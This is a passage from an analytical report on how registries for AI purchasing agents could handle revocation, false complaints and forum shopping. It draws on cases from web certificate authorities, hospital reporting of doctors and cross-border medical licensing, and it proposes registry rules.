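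If one agent in 1,000 is revoked and $200 is at risk, a check still saves the supplier an average of only 20 cents an order, or $96 a day across the purchasing agent's 480 daily orders. If connecting to the registry costs $10,000 in software work, the supplier recovers that in about three and a half months, or almost three years if it bears only a tenth of the losses. A small shop that gets one such order a day would need well over a century, even if it bore all the losses.

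These estimates assume that revoked agents buy from all shops equally. In practice they would seek out shops that don't check credentials, so the shops with the least reason to connect would gradually attract more of the fraud. The estimates also apply only to agents that present a credential. Agents that buy through a shop's ordinary web pages, as most did in Forter's latest figures, don't have to present one.

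Small sellers would do better to let their payment company check for them, since it can connect to the registry once and spread the cost over millions of orders. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of AI agents and are working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. If a network declined payments from revoked agents, suppliers that take payment before shipping would be protected without having to check agents themselves, but suppliers that ship first and send an invoice due in 30 days would not.

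Liability rules could change the incentives more directly. Under the A-corp proposal of Arbel and colleagues, an order with a valid token binds the buyer. If a token counts as valid whenever its signature and spending limit are in order, the buyer must pay even after a revocation, so the supplier has no reason to check for one. If revocation makes the token invalid, the supplier bears the loss and therefore has a strong reason to check. The law or the contract would need to specify which rule applies and when a revocation takes effect.

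A payment network could instead make the supplier bear the loss unless it had checked, and make the registry pay if the supplier had received a wrong "good". The supplier could prove that it had checked by keeping the signed status with the order, but it would have no such proof that a query had gone unanswered. Excusing suppliers whose queries failed would therefore also excuse those that never asked, so a supplier without a signed answer should bear the loss, except perhaps during outages recorded by an independent monitor.

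## Failure to revoke, and revocation by mistake

A supplier can check the credential behind every order and still accept a bad order, because the registry may delay a revocation that it knows it should make. Certificate authorities and hospitals have both delayed sanctions that their own rules required. They have also sanctioned holders who had done nothing wrong. An issuer that hurries to avoid delays will probably revoke more credentials by mistake.

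### Why issuers hold back

An issuer often loses a paying customer when it revokes a credential, but it bears little of the cost of waiting. If an operator pays a registry $1,000 a year, the registry loses that income by revoking the credential, while an hour's delay can cost a supplier $4,000 and costs the registry nothing. If the registry had to repay a tenth of suppliers' losses from the moment it received a valid report, each hour of delay would cost it $400, and a delay of more than two and a half hours would cost it more than the annual fee.

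Revocation also does visible damage. A company whose certificate stops working loses business that day and knows whom to blame, while the victim of a fake website may never learn that an issuer could have prevented the fraud. This difference can deter an issuer from revoking even when it has no money at stake. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free, left more than a million of them in force past the revocation deadline in 2020.

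### DigiCert and the restraining order

In July 2024 the certificate authority DigiCert found that it had been incorrectly checking some customers' control of their domain names. Customers using the affected method publish a random value in the domain's records, with an underscore before it. DigiCert's system had left out the underscore, which might have allowed an outsider to get a certificate for someone else's domain, according to Palmer's *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024). Industry rules give an authority 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence that such a check is unreliable.

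Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322*, the company's incident report, gives this timeline (in UTC):

- 29 July, 02:17: DigiCert reports the error publicly.
- 29 July, 22:36: It has a list of the affected certificates and tells customers that it will revoke them within 24 hours.
- 30 July, 11:33: It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it.
- 30 July, 19:01: The court grants a temporary restraining order.
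- 30 July, 19:52: DigiCert decides to delay revocation by up to 120 hours.
- 3 August, 20:47: It reports that it has revoked all 83,267 certificates.

DigiCert finished revoking the certificates 118 hours after it had the list of those affected, and more than 138 hours after its first public report. Compiling the list took 20 hours because only one team had access to the data and that team was not readily available. The rules were ambiguous about when the 24-hour period began, so DigiCert counted from when it had the serial numbers, as it always had. A thief with the purchasing agent's key could place about $81,000 of orders in those 20 hours.

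The customer was Alegeus, which runs a payment platform for health benefits. It told the court that it had to coordinate new certificates with hundreds of clients, and that its contracts generally promised them much more than 24 hours' notice. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order after hearing only one side. The CA/Browser Forum, which writes the industry's rules, explains in its slides *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) that the applicant must show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that it is likely to win the case, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Alegeus argued that millions of consumers would suffer, that a short delay would not hurt DigiCert, and that DigiCert had made the error.

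The main agreement between Alegeus and DigiCert helped Alegeus because it was, by its own terms, the entire agreement between them and, Palmer notes, contained nothing relevant about revocation. DigiCert's standard terms did allow it to revoke without notice when industry rules required it, but according to the slides, the court had not received all the contract documents. An agent registry can easily avoid this problem by putting its right to suspend and revoke in the main contract.

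The order protected one customer, but DigiCert delayed revocation for all of them. Until then it had refused every request for more time, so it had no record of who had a good reason. That evening it posted a notice on its status page inviting customers to email their "exceptional circumstances" (DigiCert, 2024). So many replied that on 1 August the staff stopped sorting the requests and postponed all revocations until 3 August, except for customers who had finished replacing their certificates. The main reason customers gave was "not enough time". A registry that wants to allow exceptions should therefore define them and record who qualifies before it needs them.

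DigiCert had also asked Google's Chrome team about a delay. The team answered that it had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. This left the decision to DigiCert, which the customers were paying.

#### Whether the delay was reasonable

A reader of Palmer's article, signing as Alex, asked what risk there was in not revoking Alegeus's certificates, since Alegeus had plainly authorised them. Alex added that revoking them on time was certain to disrupt healthcare systems. Palmer had already answered a similar objection in *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* (Ladd, 2024), a thread on Mozilla's mailing list, arguing that anyone who wants to keep such a certificate must prove that it is safe. Palmer also argued that the authorities usually suspend a dangerously unfit driver without waiting for a convenient date.

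Alex was probably right about Alegeus, because an impostor would be unlikely to have gone to court under that company's name. But DigiCert had 83,267 certificates to consider and could not confirm each holder's identity in a day. In the discussion of DigiCert's report, a Chrome engineer suggested that authorities check each customer by several independent methods at the outset, so that a flaw in one method would not necessarily require revocation. An agent registry could likewise confirm an operator through both the company register and the operator's bank.

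Another participant said DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and notified customers afterwards, which would have left nobody time to sue. That would suit a stolen key, but here it would have shut down thousands of genuine websites without warning because of DigiCert's mistake. In the mailing-list thread, Mike Shaver worried that in the longer term a court order might be cheaper than replacing certificates. If so, holders would have a reason to spend money on lawyers instead of on software that replaces certificates quickly.

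### Let's Encrypt's three million certificates

Let's Encrypt had faced a bigger revocation in 2020. Domain owners can publish records listing which authorities may issue certificates for their domains, and an authority must check these records shortly before issuing. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) explains that when a request covered several domains that needed a second check, the software checked one of them several times instead of checking each one. Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke about three million certificates, 2.6% of its active total, by 5 March, five days after it found the bug.

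Let's Encrypt also asked Mozilla for an exemption. According to the incident report, *Let's Encrypt: Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug* (jaas, 2020), Mozilla replied that it grants none and that each authority must decide for itself whether revoking on time would do more harm than good. By the deadline, Let's Encrypt had revoked 1,711,396 certificates, or 56%. Customers had already replaced nearly all of these, so revoking them broke little. Let's Encrypt gave top priority to 445 certificates for domains whose records forbade it to issue, because those were the most likely to have been issued in error. The last of the remaining certificates expired or lost their validity on 29 May, 85 days after the deadline.

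Let's Encrypt waited because it expected blocked visitors to look up how to turn off revocation checks and then leave them off. The top search result for Firefox's error message explained how. Let's Encrypt didn't estimate how many people would do this, but the risk applies to agents too, because a supplier whose software suddenly rejects half its regular customers may well switch off the check the same day.

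The incident led Let's Encrypt to help develop a standard called ARI, which lets a certificate authority tell a customer's software to renew a certificate early. The only improvement DigiCert planned after its own incident was to adopt ARI by December 2024. ARI can't help customers who replace certificates by hand, and DigiCert wrote that the vast majority of organisations do.

### What disciplines an issuer

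Browser makers can punish a certificate authority severely, because a public website has little use for a certificate that browsers reject. Google did this to Entrust in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, unmet commitments to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Many of the failures were late revocations, according to Palmer. On most platforms, Chrome began to show a full-page warning for websites with Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024.

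The penalty was designed to hurt Entrust's future sales more than its existing customers. Older certificates kept working until they expired, which gave website owners time to move to another authority. Counterparties that lose confidence in an agent registry could do the same by refusing its new credentials and honouring the old ones until they expire.

However, Google acted only after years of failures, and a month after the announcement DigiCert missed its deadline despite the threat of removal. Chrome's team told DigiCert that this delay alone was not grounds for enforcement. The threat is probably weaker against a very large issuer, since removing it would disrupt more websites. It would be weaker still if it depended on individual suppliers. A single parts supplier that refused a registry's credentials would mostly turn away its own customers, so a payment network or a large marketplace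 would have to take on the browser makers' role.

Rule-makers have since tried to make authorities practise revoking certificates. *MRSP 3.0*, a discussion of changes to Mozilla's policy, proposed yearly tests in which an authority revokes 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days. It also proposed contracts that oblige customers to cooperate. A CA/Browser Forum ballot (2025) proposed that all authorities test their mass revocation plans every year. Let's Encrypt (2026) ran its drill on a test system and revoked no real certificates. Such a drill tests the authority's procedures but can't show how many customers would lose service in a real revocation.

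Certificate authorities still miss revocation deadlines. The Chinese authority SHECA missed one on 13 October 2025 and rescheduled the remaining revocations for 21 October (wangjiatai, *SHECA*, 2025). Microsoft PKI Services missed a five-day deadline for revoking certificates affected by a copy-and-paste typo in a policy document. In April 2026 SSL.com carried out a mass revocation over a rule violation that it said was not a security issue (*Compliance Update*, 2026). If a typo triggers the same penalty as a real danger, customers will stop treating revocation as urgent. An agent registry should reserve its shortest deadlines for cases where someone could lose money.

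### Hospitals that never report

Hospitals are in a similar position when they sanction doctors. A US hospital grants doctors privileges, which are permissions to treat patients or perform particular procedures there. If it restricts a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, it must report this to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that other hospitals consult before hiring. It must also report a doctor who resigns while under investigation or to avoid one.

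About 45% of US hospitals had filed no report of this kind in the data bank's 33 years, according to federal figures in Gothamist's *She felt ‘like a human septic tank.’* (2023). HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, put the share at about 75% after the first three years, and the consumer group Public Citizen put it at almost 50% as of December 2007. The share tends to fall over time even if hospitals become no more diligent, because a single report permanently removes a hospital from this group. A drop of about five percentage points between 2007 and 2023 is therefore a poor result.

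Some of these hospitals may have had nothing to report. Singh's *Are clinical privileges action reports to the NPDB linked with hospital characteristics?* found that the odds of reporting were about nine times as high for hospitals with 400 or more beds as for those with fewer than 100. Large hospitals have more doctors and so more reportable cases, which could account for much of the gap. The 45% figure therefore doesn't measure how many reportable cases hospitals concealed.

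Audits of individual files are better evidence. *Veterans Health Care* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined how five veterans' hospitals and clinics handled concerns about 104 doctors and other providers between January 2020 and July 2024. In seven cases, officials never began deciding whether to report the provider, despite documented concerns. Of 28 reports to state licensing boards, 18 took longer than the 100 days suggested by policy, and the slowest took 763 days. One facility let a provider keep treating patients while all of the provider's privileges were suspended. The facilities had detailed rules and a tracking tool, but none could give GAO a complete and accurate list of the providers it had reviewed or reported. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent the whole system.

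Hospitals can also avoid reporting without breaking the rules. Gothamist reported on an obstetrician who had lost a New York licence and later worked in Oklahoma. One hospital there suspended the doctor's privileges, settled the matter within 30 days and wrote that there was "no reportable event". At another, the medical director stopped the doctor from performing one type of operation, but recorded that the doctor had given up the privilege "voluntarily". When the doctor resigned, the hospital reportedly negotiated the contents of its attestation with the doctor, agreeing to tell anyone who asked that the doctor had held privileges "in good standing" until then.

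The law professor Nadia Sawicki told Gothamist that reporting a doctor harms a hospital's reputation and that failing to report one carries little risk, because practically nobody will find out. *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* describes a health system that admitted letting two surgeons resign while on leave without reporting either. If agent registries had to share only suspensions longer than a day, some would end theirs after 23 hours. Registries should share every suspension and its length.

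Licensing boards can be slow as well. Washington state law requires the medical board to notify the media when it charges a doctor. The board waited six weeks to do so after charging a doctor whom patients had repeatedly accused of sexual misconduct, according to Hiruko (2026), in *Washington Law Says to Alert the Public When Doctors Are Accused*. The doctor kept seeing patients, one of whom alleges abuse during those weeks.

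### The case for a remedy

These delays suggest that issuers should act faster, but doctors and website owners have reason to object. Their argument runs:

1. Withdrawing a credential quickly limits the harm that a bad holder can do.
2. Acting quickly means acting before the holder has had a hearing.
3. Without a hearing the issuer makes more mistakes, and honest holders pay for them.
4. A system that revokes quickly therefore needs a remedy for those it wrongly revokes.

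The first premise is easy to accept for the purchasing agent, since each hour saved prevents the theft of $4,000. The second depends on what is in dispute. A registry can confirm that a thief has the key without hearing from the operator, but it needs to hear from the operator if a supplier says the agent ordered the wrong parts. At one facility GAO visited, officials sometimes waited until after a hearing to decide whether to report a doctor to the state. Written policy required them to start the process immediately, but headquarters said they could wait.

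There is less evidence for the third premise, revocation by mistake, than for the failure to revoke. GAO found one provider whom a facility may have reported without the required hearing. The American Medical Association has called the data bank "riddled with duplicate entries [and] inaccurate data", according to the health journalists' association AHCJ, but the AMA was arguing against opening the data to the public. The *Doe v Rodgers Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023) argues to the Supreme Court that the data bank denies doctors due process and so shuts them out of their profession. None of these sources shows how often reports are wrong.

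However, issuers do sometimes revoke credentials by mistake. In February 2026, when staff at SHECA revoked some certificates, a software bug also revoked one of its subordinate authorities, an intermediate issuer with its own signing key. Nobody noticed for two days, and the bug had been in the system since March 2024, according to SHECA's incident report (2026). Issuers may also revoke for bad reasons. In the discussion of its 2024 incident, DigiCert said some authorities had used the threat of revocation to keep customers from leaving.

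Even if only a small share of revocations are wrong, that is a reason to make correction quick rather than to make revocation slow. The correction process also has to be able to review the original decision. In December 2025 a federal court ruled that the data bank need not consider whether a hospital had followed its own bylaws before reporting a surgeon (Bloomberg Law, *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims*, 2025). A doctor whose hospital skipped a required step may therefore have to challenge the hospital itself while the report stays on file.

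### A rival's false complaint

Suppose a manufacturer's rival wants the same scarce parts and tells the registry that the manufacturer's purchasing agent is placing unauthorised orders. If the registry suspends the agent because of the complaint and takes 30 days to investigate, the manufacturer misses 14,400 orders, worth $2.88 million, and the rival has spent nothing. Investigations can take longer. GAO looked at 23 reviews of suspended providers that policy suggested finishing in 30 days, and only two were on time.

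The registry has to decide how likely the complaint must be before it acts. Let *p* be the chance that the complaint is true. Stopping a bad agent saves $4,000 an hour, and stopping an honest one might cost its principal $1,000 an hour in idle machines. A suspension is then worthwhile if:

*4,000p > 1,000(1 − p)*

So *p* must exceed 20%. If the registry becomes known for suspending agents on request, rivals will send more false complaints, and *p* may drop below that level.

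The registry could instead mark the credential "on hold", so that suppliers would accept orders but not ship them until the registry decides whether to revoke it. This would still stop a thief from receiving parts. If briefly delaying an order costs $2, a hold costs an honest buyer $40 an hour, which makes it worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1%. The rival also gains much less, because suppliers set the parts aside for the manufacturer. The higher threshold would still apply to sellers that deliver instantly.

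A registry could demand a deposit from complainants and keep it if the complaint proves false. If the rival would gain $500 an hour from a four-hour suspension, and the registry detects half of false complaints, the deposit must be at least $4,000 to make lying unprofitable. But an honest supplier with an unpaid $200 invoice would not put down $4,000. Requiring evidence works better. A complaint about an unauthorised order should include the order and its signature. A rival that has never traded with the agent would not have these. The registry can then ask the manufacturer whether it wanted the parts.

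### Leaked keys and misconduct

The false complaint works only because the registry has to judge what the agent did. With a leaked key, it has to judge only whether someone else can use the key. The two grounds call for different treatment:

| | Leaked key | Suspected misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A new message of the registry's choosing, signed with the key | Signed orders, delivery records and the principal's answer |
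| What the registry withdraws | The credential for that key, permanently | The operator's good standing, until a review |
| What an honest operator does next | Gets a credential for a new key | Answers the complaint or appeals |
| Effect of a new key | Solves the problem | None; the operator stays suspended |
| Orders from before the withdrawal | Doubtful back to the time of the theft | Still binding |

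A leaked key can never become safe again, because a thief may keep a copy. Web certificate authorities therefore do not reinstate revoked certificates. Revoking a certificate over a mistaken report of a leaked key does limited damage if the operator can get a replacement within minutes. A registry needs to be able to lift a suspension for misconduct, because the accused operator may be innocent or may fix the fault.

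A single "revoked" flag works badly for both leaked keys and misconduct. If the flag is permanent, an operator later cleared of misconduct will still have a revoked credential on its record. If staff can lift it, someone may one day lift it for a leaked key. Suppliers also need to know why a credential was revoked, because they should accept a new one from the same operator the next day if the key leaked, but refuse it if the ground was misconduct.

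Web certificate revocations are sometimes reversed, although they shouldn't be. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii, 2021) tracked about 1.08 million revoked certificates from shortly before they expired and found 589, from 13 authorities, whose status changed from "revoked" to "good". Most changed after expiry, when the effect was small, but one belonging to JPMorgan Chase changed to good and then back to revoked. Authorities don't have to keep a certificate's status after the certificate expires, and Let's Encrypt's revocations disappeared within three days of expiry. Korzhitskii therefore recommends a permanent public record of revocations. Agent registries would need such a record even more, because they will routinely lift suspensions, and outsiders must be able to tell whether a suspension was lifted properly or by mistake.

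Some approvals end automatically when a requirement lapses. According to guidance from the National Practitioner Data Bank, if a doctor's specialist certification expires and the hospital's bylaws automatically end the doctor's privileges, the hospital should not report this, because no one has judged the doctor's work. An AI agent's operator might lose its approval because it forgot to renew its insurance, but suppliers should see a different status from the one used for fraud.

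### Rules for an agent registry

**Who may trigger a suspension.** An operator should be able to revoke its own key immediately and without giving a reason, and a principal should be able to do the same with its mandate. Suppliers should be able to trigger only a hold, and the registry's staff should decide on any full suspension. Two people should approve any revocation that affects many operators at once, because SHECA's accident shows how much one command can affect.

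A message signed with the leaked key should be enough evidence for immediate revocation, whoever sends it. The registry should also accept an operator's report that its own key was stolen, once it has checked that the report came from the operator. In misconduct cases, a signed order that the principal disowns should justify a hold, but the registry should hear from the operator before imposing anything longer.

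A hold could lapse after four hours unless a named reviewer extends it and signs a written explanation. The veterans' hospitals had only a suggested limit, and 25 of their 36 suspensions ran past 30 days. Officials there blamed a shortage of reviewers, who also had to treat patients. A registry should therefore pay people to do reviews and have some on duty at night. It should also refuse a second hold on the same evidence, so that a rival can't keep a hold in place by filing the same complaint every four hours.

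Someone who did not make the original decision should hear any appeal, with a deadline measured in days. That person should be able to examine the facts as well as the paperwork and correct the status at its source. The registry should then send the correction to every recipient of the original notice.

A short list of codes would be enough to tell counterparties why a credential's status changed: leaked key, registry's error, administrative lapse, complaint under review, and misconduct found. The web's reason codes are used inconsistently, and Mozilla proposed changes to the rules on them in October 2025, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 66 Meeting in Warsaw, Poland* (2025). The code for a pending complaint needs particular care. The data bank's guidebook, quoted in *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt* (2025), describes the data bank as "primarily a flagging system" that may prompt a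 fuller review of the doctor. A hospital's staff can carry out that review, but a supplier's software will probably reject the order unless the status includes an instruction to hold it.

The registry should pay for its own mistakes, and complainants should pay for reports they knew were false. The registry could afford to pay for honest mistakes if it used holds. If nine out of ten holds proved groundless and each lasted four hours, compensation would be $1,440 for every thief caught, while catching a thief four hours earlier saves suppliers $16,000.

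A registry that pays only for wrongful suspensions has another reason to do nothing. It should also be liable for the same share of losses from late action. If it pays a tenth of both kinds of loss, a wrong hold costs it $4 an hour and a missed thief $400, so it should still act when the chance of guilt reaches about 1%. If it pays for wrong holds in full but for only a tenth of suppliers' losses, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the registry will let through some thieves it should have stopped.

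Existing agent proposals cover parts of this problem. KYA-OS lets a manufacturer suspend or revoke its own mandate. A registry could use the W3C and IETF status lists for both grounds, but it would still have to write its own rules on evidence, time limits, appeals and compensation. The drafts by Sharif and Singla limit how long a registry can take to publish a revocation, but not how long it can take to decide on one.

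## Forum shopping among issuers and jurisdictions

Forum shopping means choosing the issuer or jurisdiction that is most likely to approve, or least likely to know about a past sanction or take it into account. Even a prompt and fair suspension protects only the suppliers that depend on the registry that imposed it. If the parts supplier accepts credentials from ten registries, an operator suspended by one can place its next order with a credential from one of the other nine.

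### Moving, disagreeing and shopping

Most people who take a qualification abroad are not forum shopping. EU countries processed nearly 185,000 applications to recognise professional qualifications between 2020 and 2024, and more than 83% succeeded, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). A nurse who moves from Lisbon to Lyon for better pay changes regulator only because the job is in another country.

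Regulators can also disagree in good faith about the same person. In 2024 a UK tribunal struck a heart surgeon off the medical register for sexual misconduct, which the surgeon denies. *Doctors sanctioned overseas able to retain licences to practise in Ireland* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports the surgeon's lawyer as saying that an Italian disciplinary procedure later found the UK proceedings deeply flawed and let the surgeon keep practising in Italy. If the Italian body examined the evidence and reached its own view, continuing to practise there was not evasion.

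Some cases are harder to classify. In 2022 the medical regulator in Saskatchewan, Canada, suspended a doctor for four months over a clinic's misleading advertising. Two years later the doctor had job offers in Ohio and West Virginia and applied for a licence in both. The doctor hid nothing, and both boards knew about the suspension. Ohio required a hearing on it, while West Virginia moved faster and granted a licence after a discussion with the doctor. The doctor, who told Canada's Investigative Journalism Bureau that "the choice was clear", then dropped the Ohio application before that state's board had decided on it.

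Forum shopping requires several issuers whose credentials counterparties will accept. If a supplier accepts credentials from only one registry, a credential from another is useless for dealing with that supplier. The issuers must also differ in what they tolerate or what they know. If they all applied the same standard to the same information without error, an operator would gain nothing by trying a second one.

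### How small errors add up

Issuers do make errors, and an applicant who can try many of them needs only one. Suppose each issuer independently rejects a bad applicant 95% of the time. The chance that *n* issuers all reject the applicant is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one approves is:

*1 − 0.95<sup>n</sup>*

| Issuers | Chance that at least one approves | Rejection rate each issuer would need to keep that chance at 5% |
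|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.9% |

With unlimited issuers, a bad applicant would need 20 attempts on average to get a credential. If each application cost $1,000, that would total $20,000, which is as much as the purchasing agent orders in five hours.

The result depends heavily on the simplifying assumption that issuers decide independently. Suppose 19 of 20 issuers reject every bad applicant and the twentieth accepts everyone. The average rejection rate is still 95%, but an applicant who knows which issuer is lax succeeds at the first attempt. Suppose instead that all the issuers search the same database, which lacks 5% of sanctions. Every issuer then approves the applicants whose sanctions are missing and rejects the rest, so a bad applicant's chance of approval stays at 5% however many issuers there are.

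Real issuers probably fall somewhere in between. They share some information, and applicants learn from one another which issuers are lenient. An issuer that hears of earlier refusals can examine the applicant more closely, which makes each further attempt less likely to succeed.

### The investigation into banned doctors

In October 2025 about 50 news organisations published *Bad Practice*, an investigation into doctors who had lost a licence in one country and held one in another. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, led it with the Norwegian newspaper VG and The Times of London. OCCRP's data team started work in May 2025, after a partner had noticed the pattern in one country. OCCRP's *Ill-Gotten Grains* (2025), an issue of its newsletter, and the partners' reports describe the method:

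1. For each country, the team looked for a list of licensed doctors and a list of disciplined ones. It copied online registers, filed freedom-of-information requests and, for Germany, took data from a commercial website.
2. It combined more than 2.5 million records in a database and searched for doctors who appeared on both kinds of list. This produced thousands of possible matches.
3. Reporters checked whether each match was really one person and looked for the documents behind the ban. The GMC, the UK's medical regulator, deletes decisions from its website after ten years, so they recovered some from a public web archive.
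4. They phoned workplaces, made online appointments or visited in person to find out whether the doctors were still practising.

OCCRP asked the European Commission for every alert and email notification from 2016 to July 2025 about restricted or banned doctors, and received more than 17,000.

*Bad Practice* (Fülöp, Hrňová and colleagues, 2025) reports over 100 confirmed cases of doctors banned in one country and licensed in another, most of whom were still practising. The Investigative Journalism Bureau adds that dozens more had moved after a reprimand or suspension. One surgeon, who a UK tribunal found had put breast implants into a patient against the patient's express wishes, now practises in Spain.

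Some of the banned doctors obtained a new licence, while others returned to a country where they already had one. A stricter application process could have stopped only the first group. The second group did not need to apply again, so the other country's regulator could have stopped them only by learning of the ban and reviewing a licence it had already granted. An operator with credentials from two registries would be in the same position as the second group if one registry revoked its credential.

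### Why the bans did not carry over

EU law requires member states to warn each other when they restrict or ban a doctor, even temporarily. They send these alerts through the Internal Market Information system (IMI), an online network for national authorities. The investigation found failures at nearly every stage.

The Irish Times reports that Malta, Estonia and Greece rarely send alerts, and that Switzerland has no access to the system. In Slovakia, reporters knew of 19 cases, but the responsible ministry had reported only three. The ministry said it bases its reports on information from the courts. A regulator elsewhere that searched IMI for one of the other 16 doctors would have found nothing, just as it would for a doctor with a clean record.

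Some authorities don't act on the alerts they receive. The EU's auditors noted in 2024 that authorities were not legally required to consult the register of alerts (IEU Monitoring). The Romanian Medical College, responding to the investigation, said it did not have to act on alerts, OCCRP reports. Norway had looked into 12 of the doctors before the investigation, but errors had stopped its work on their cases.

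When a warning between regulators fails, it can be hard to tell who was at fault. The UK suspended a doctor in 2015 and 2016 and struck the doctor off in 2023, after a patient's death, but the doctor is still on the Slovak register. Slovak reporters could not determine whether British authorities had failed to send an alert in 2015 or Slovak authorities had failed to read it. A delivery receipt would settle this, and agent registries could easily require one for each notice.

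National law can make a foreign ban irrelevant. The Czech Medical Chamber requires applicants to show that it has not expelled them in the past five years, but it does not consider expulsions by foreign bodies. The director of its office agrees that this is a loophole. According to OCCRP, doctors in Finland can lose their licences only for crimes connected with their work, so a conviction for a violent crime outside work may not affect the licence.

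Many regulators rely on doctors to report their own sanctions. One doctor licensed in Ontario failed to mention a Florida complaint on six years of annual forms. North Carolina and New York also penalised the doctor for not disclosing it. Ontario's regulator received Florida's report on the case in March 2018, but a tribunal did not suspend the doctor until December 2021, almost four years later. The doctor told the Investigative Journalism Bureau that the prescriptions behind the Florida case were for legitimate medical reasons.

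The UK lost access to IMI through Brexit. The GMC still exchanges information with individual regulators, but it said that some do not routinely share robust information about unfit doctors and that the problem had become significantly worse (Dean, 2025, *Post Brexit GMC wants better EU data to stop doctors banned abroad*). An information-sharing arrangement can therefore lapse for political reasons while many of the licences that depended on it stay valid.

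The Independent's *Streeting orders urgent review after banned doctors found working for NHS* reports that the GMC also registered some doctors despite knowing of a foreign sanction. One was a psychiatrist whom Nova Scotia had suspended for four months over the sexual harassment of colleagues. The psychiatrist, who denies the allegations, described Nova Scotia's letter of good standing as "terrible". They say a UK panel reviewed the case and that they took a course on professional boundaries before getting a licence. Better information-sharing would not have changed the outcome, because the GMC had the information and weighed it, though critics may think it judged wrongly. Patients still could not see the Canadian finding on the psychiatrist's UK profile.

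### What governments have done since

The first reactions were quick. Norway reopened its 12 cases, and its health minister suggested a joint register of doctors' authorisations for the EU and its closest neighbours, according to OCCRP's *Health Officials Call For Action Over Banned Doctors Still Practicing in Europe* (2025). Regulators in Germany, Spain and Cyprus confirmed they were investigating individual doctors. The UK's health secretary demanded an explanation from the GMC after The Times found 22 doctors whose UK records omitted foreign sanctions or restrictions.

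The GMC said it was reviewing 26 cases, but that 25 of those doctors had no current licence to practise in the UK. They may have worked there earlier. The count of 22 is therefore better evidence of gaps in the UK's records than of how many banned doctors were treating British patients that month.

Reform of the EU system has been slower. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Directive 2005/36/EC* (2026), published in February, mentions that the auditors found deficiencies in the use of alerts, and notes that the Commission's 2020 report had already found shortcomings in how the alert system worked. So the Commission had known of problems for at least five years when the journalists published.

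In September 2026 the Commission adopted proposals on cross-border work that it says will make qualifications easier to use in another country. They would cut the time for recognising a qualification from four months to at most eleven weeks, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas propone agilizar la homologación de títulos* (2026). This would help most applicants, who are honest, but authorities would have about a third less time to discover a foreign sanction, so automatic checks would matter more.

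Redacción Médica's *Europa descarta una homologación común y única de títulos médicos* (2026) reported on 3 December that the package would align countries' criteria for health professions without creating a single shared recognition. Each country would still make its own decision, and doctors would still have several regulators to choose from.

### How common forum shopping is

The investigation can't show how common the problem is. The reporters found the most cases in countries with open records, such as the UK, Norway and Sweden. OCCRP's editor expects that they would have confirmed many more with similar data from other countries, so the figure of 100 is a minimum. Dividing it by the 17,000 alerts would not give a rate, because the alerts cover a different set of doctors and a single case may produce several alerts.

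The investigation also can't show why the doctors moved. A Romanian doctor who returns to Romania after a UK ban may be going home rather than looking for a lenient regulator. Patients face the same risk either way. In most cases the reporters found no allegations against the doctors after the move, but this is weak evidence of safety because many countries keep complaints and sanctions secret.

Two American studies used administrative records, which cover nearly everyone in a group and so give a better estimate of rates. In *The Wandering Officer* (2020), the law professors Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport followed about 98,000 full-time police officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over three decades. In an average year, just under 1,100 working officers, or about 3% of the state's total, had previously been fired by a Florida agency. Officers fired from their last job took longer to find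 work and tended to end up at smaller agencies with less money.

Grunwald and Rappaport also found that these officers were more likely than rookies, or experienced officers who had never been fired, to lose their next job or to receive a complaint about their moral character. The data did not include the exact reasons for the dismissals, and some may have been unfair. But if most had been unfair, the fired officers should have done about as well as their colleagues in their next jobs. The smaller agencies may have hired them because they had few other applicants. If so, a new agent registry that is short of customers may likewise accept agents whose credentials were revoked elsewhere.

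In the US, one body oversees stockbrokers, while other federal and state bodies oversee investment advisers and insurance agents. Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson combined records from these separate systems in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022) to follow brokers who left the first body's oversight. They found that some brokers with serious misconduct on their records kept selling financial services under another regulator and posed a continuing risk to customers.

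The financial advisers could do much of the same work under a different licence, so they didn't need to deceive anyone into renewing the old one. Similarly, an operator that loses its approval to run "purchasing agents" might get approval for "procurement assistants" from a registry with different rules. Registries should therefore share records of sanctions across categories of agent, and describe the conduct that led to each one as well as the permission they withdrew.

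### Any authority can certify any website

Someone who hijacks a web domain can shop among certificate authorities even if none of them is lax. Any authority that browsers trust can certify any website, and the hijacker can pass the usual test of domain control at each one. Langley warned that after one authority revokes the certificate, the hijacker can go to another.

The second authority may have followed all its rules, because the first authority's revocation applies only to the old certificate and doesn't bar the thief from getting another. An authority that refused every domain with a recent revocation would mostly turn away honest owners replacing stolen keys.

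A domain owner can publish a list of the authorities permitted to issue certificates for the domain, which leaves a thief fewer authorities to try. The owner can also watch the public logs for certificates they did not request. A thief who has taken over the domain's records can defeat the list by editing it, but the logs still help the owner notice unrequested certificates.

A manufacturer could publish a signed list of the registries that may vouch for agents acting on its behalf, and suppliers would refuse credentials from any other registry. This would stop an impostor who had obtained a credential in the manufacturer's name from a careless registry not on the list. It would not restrain a dishonest operator that writes its own list, so the manufacturer needs to control the list.

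### Visa, Mastercard and Ant International

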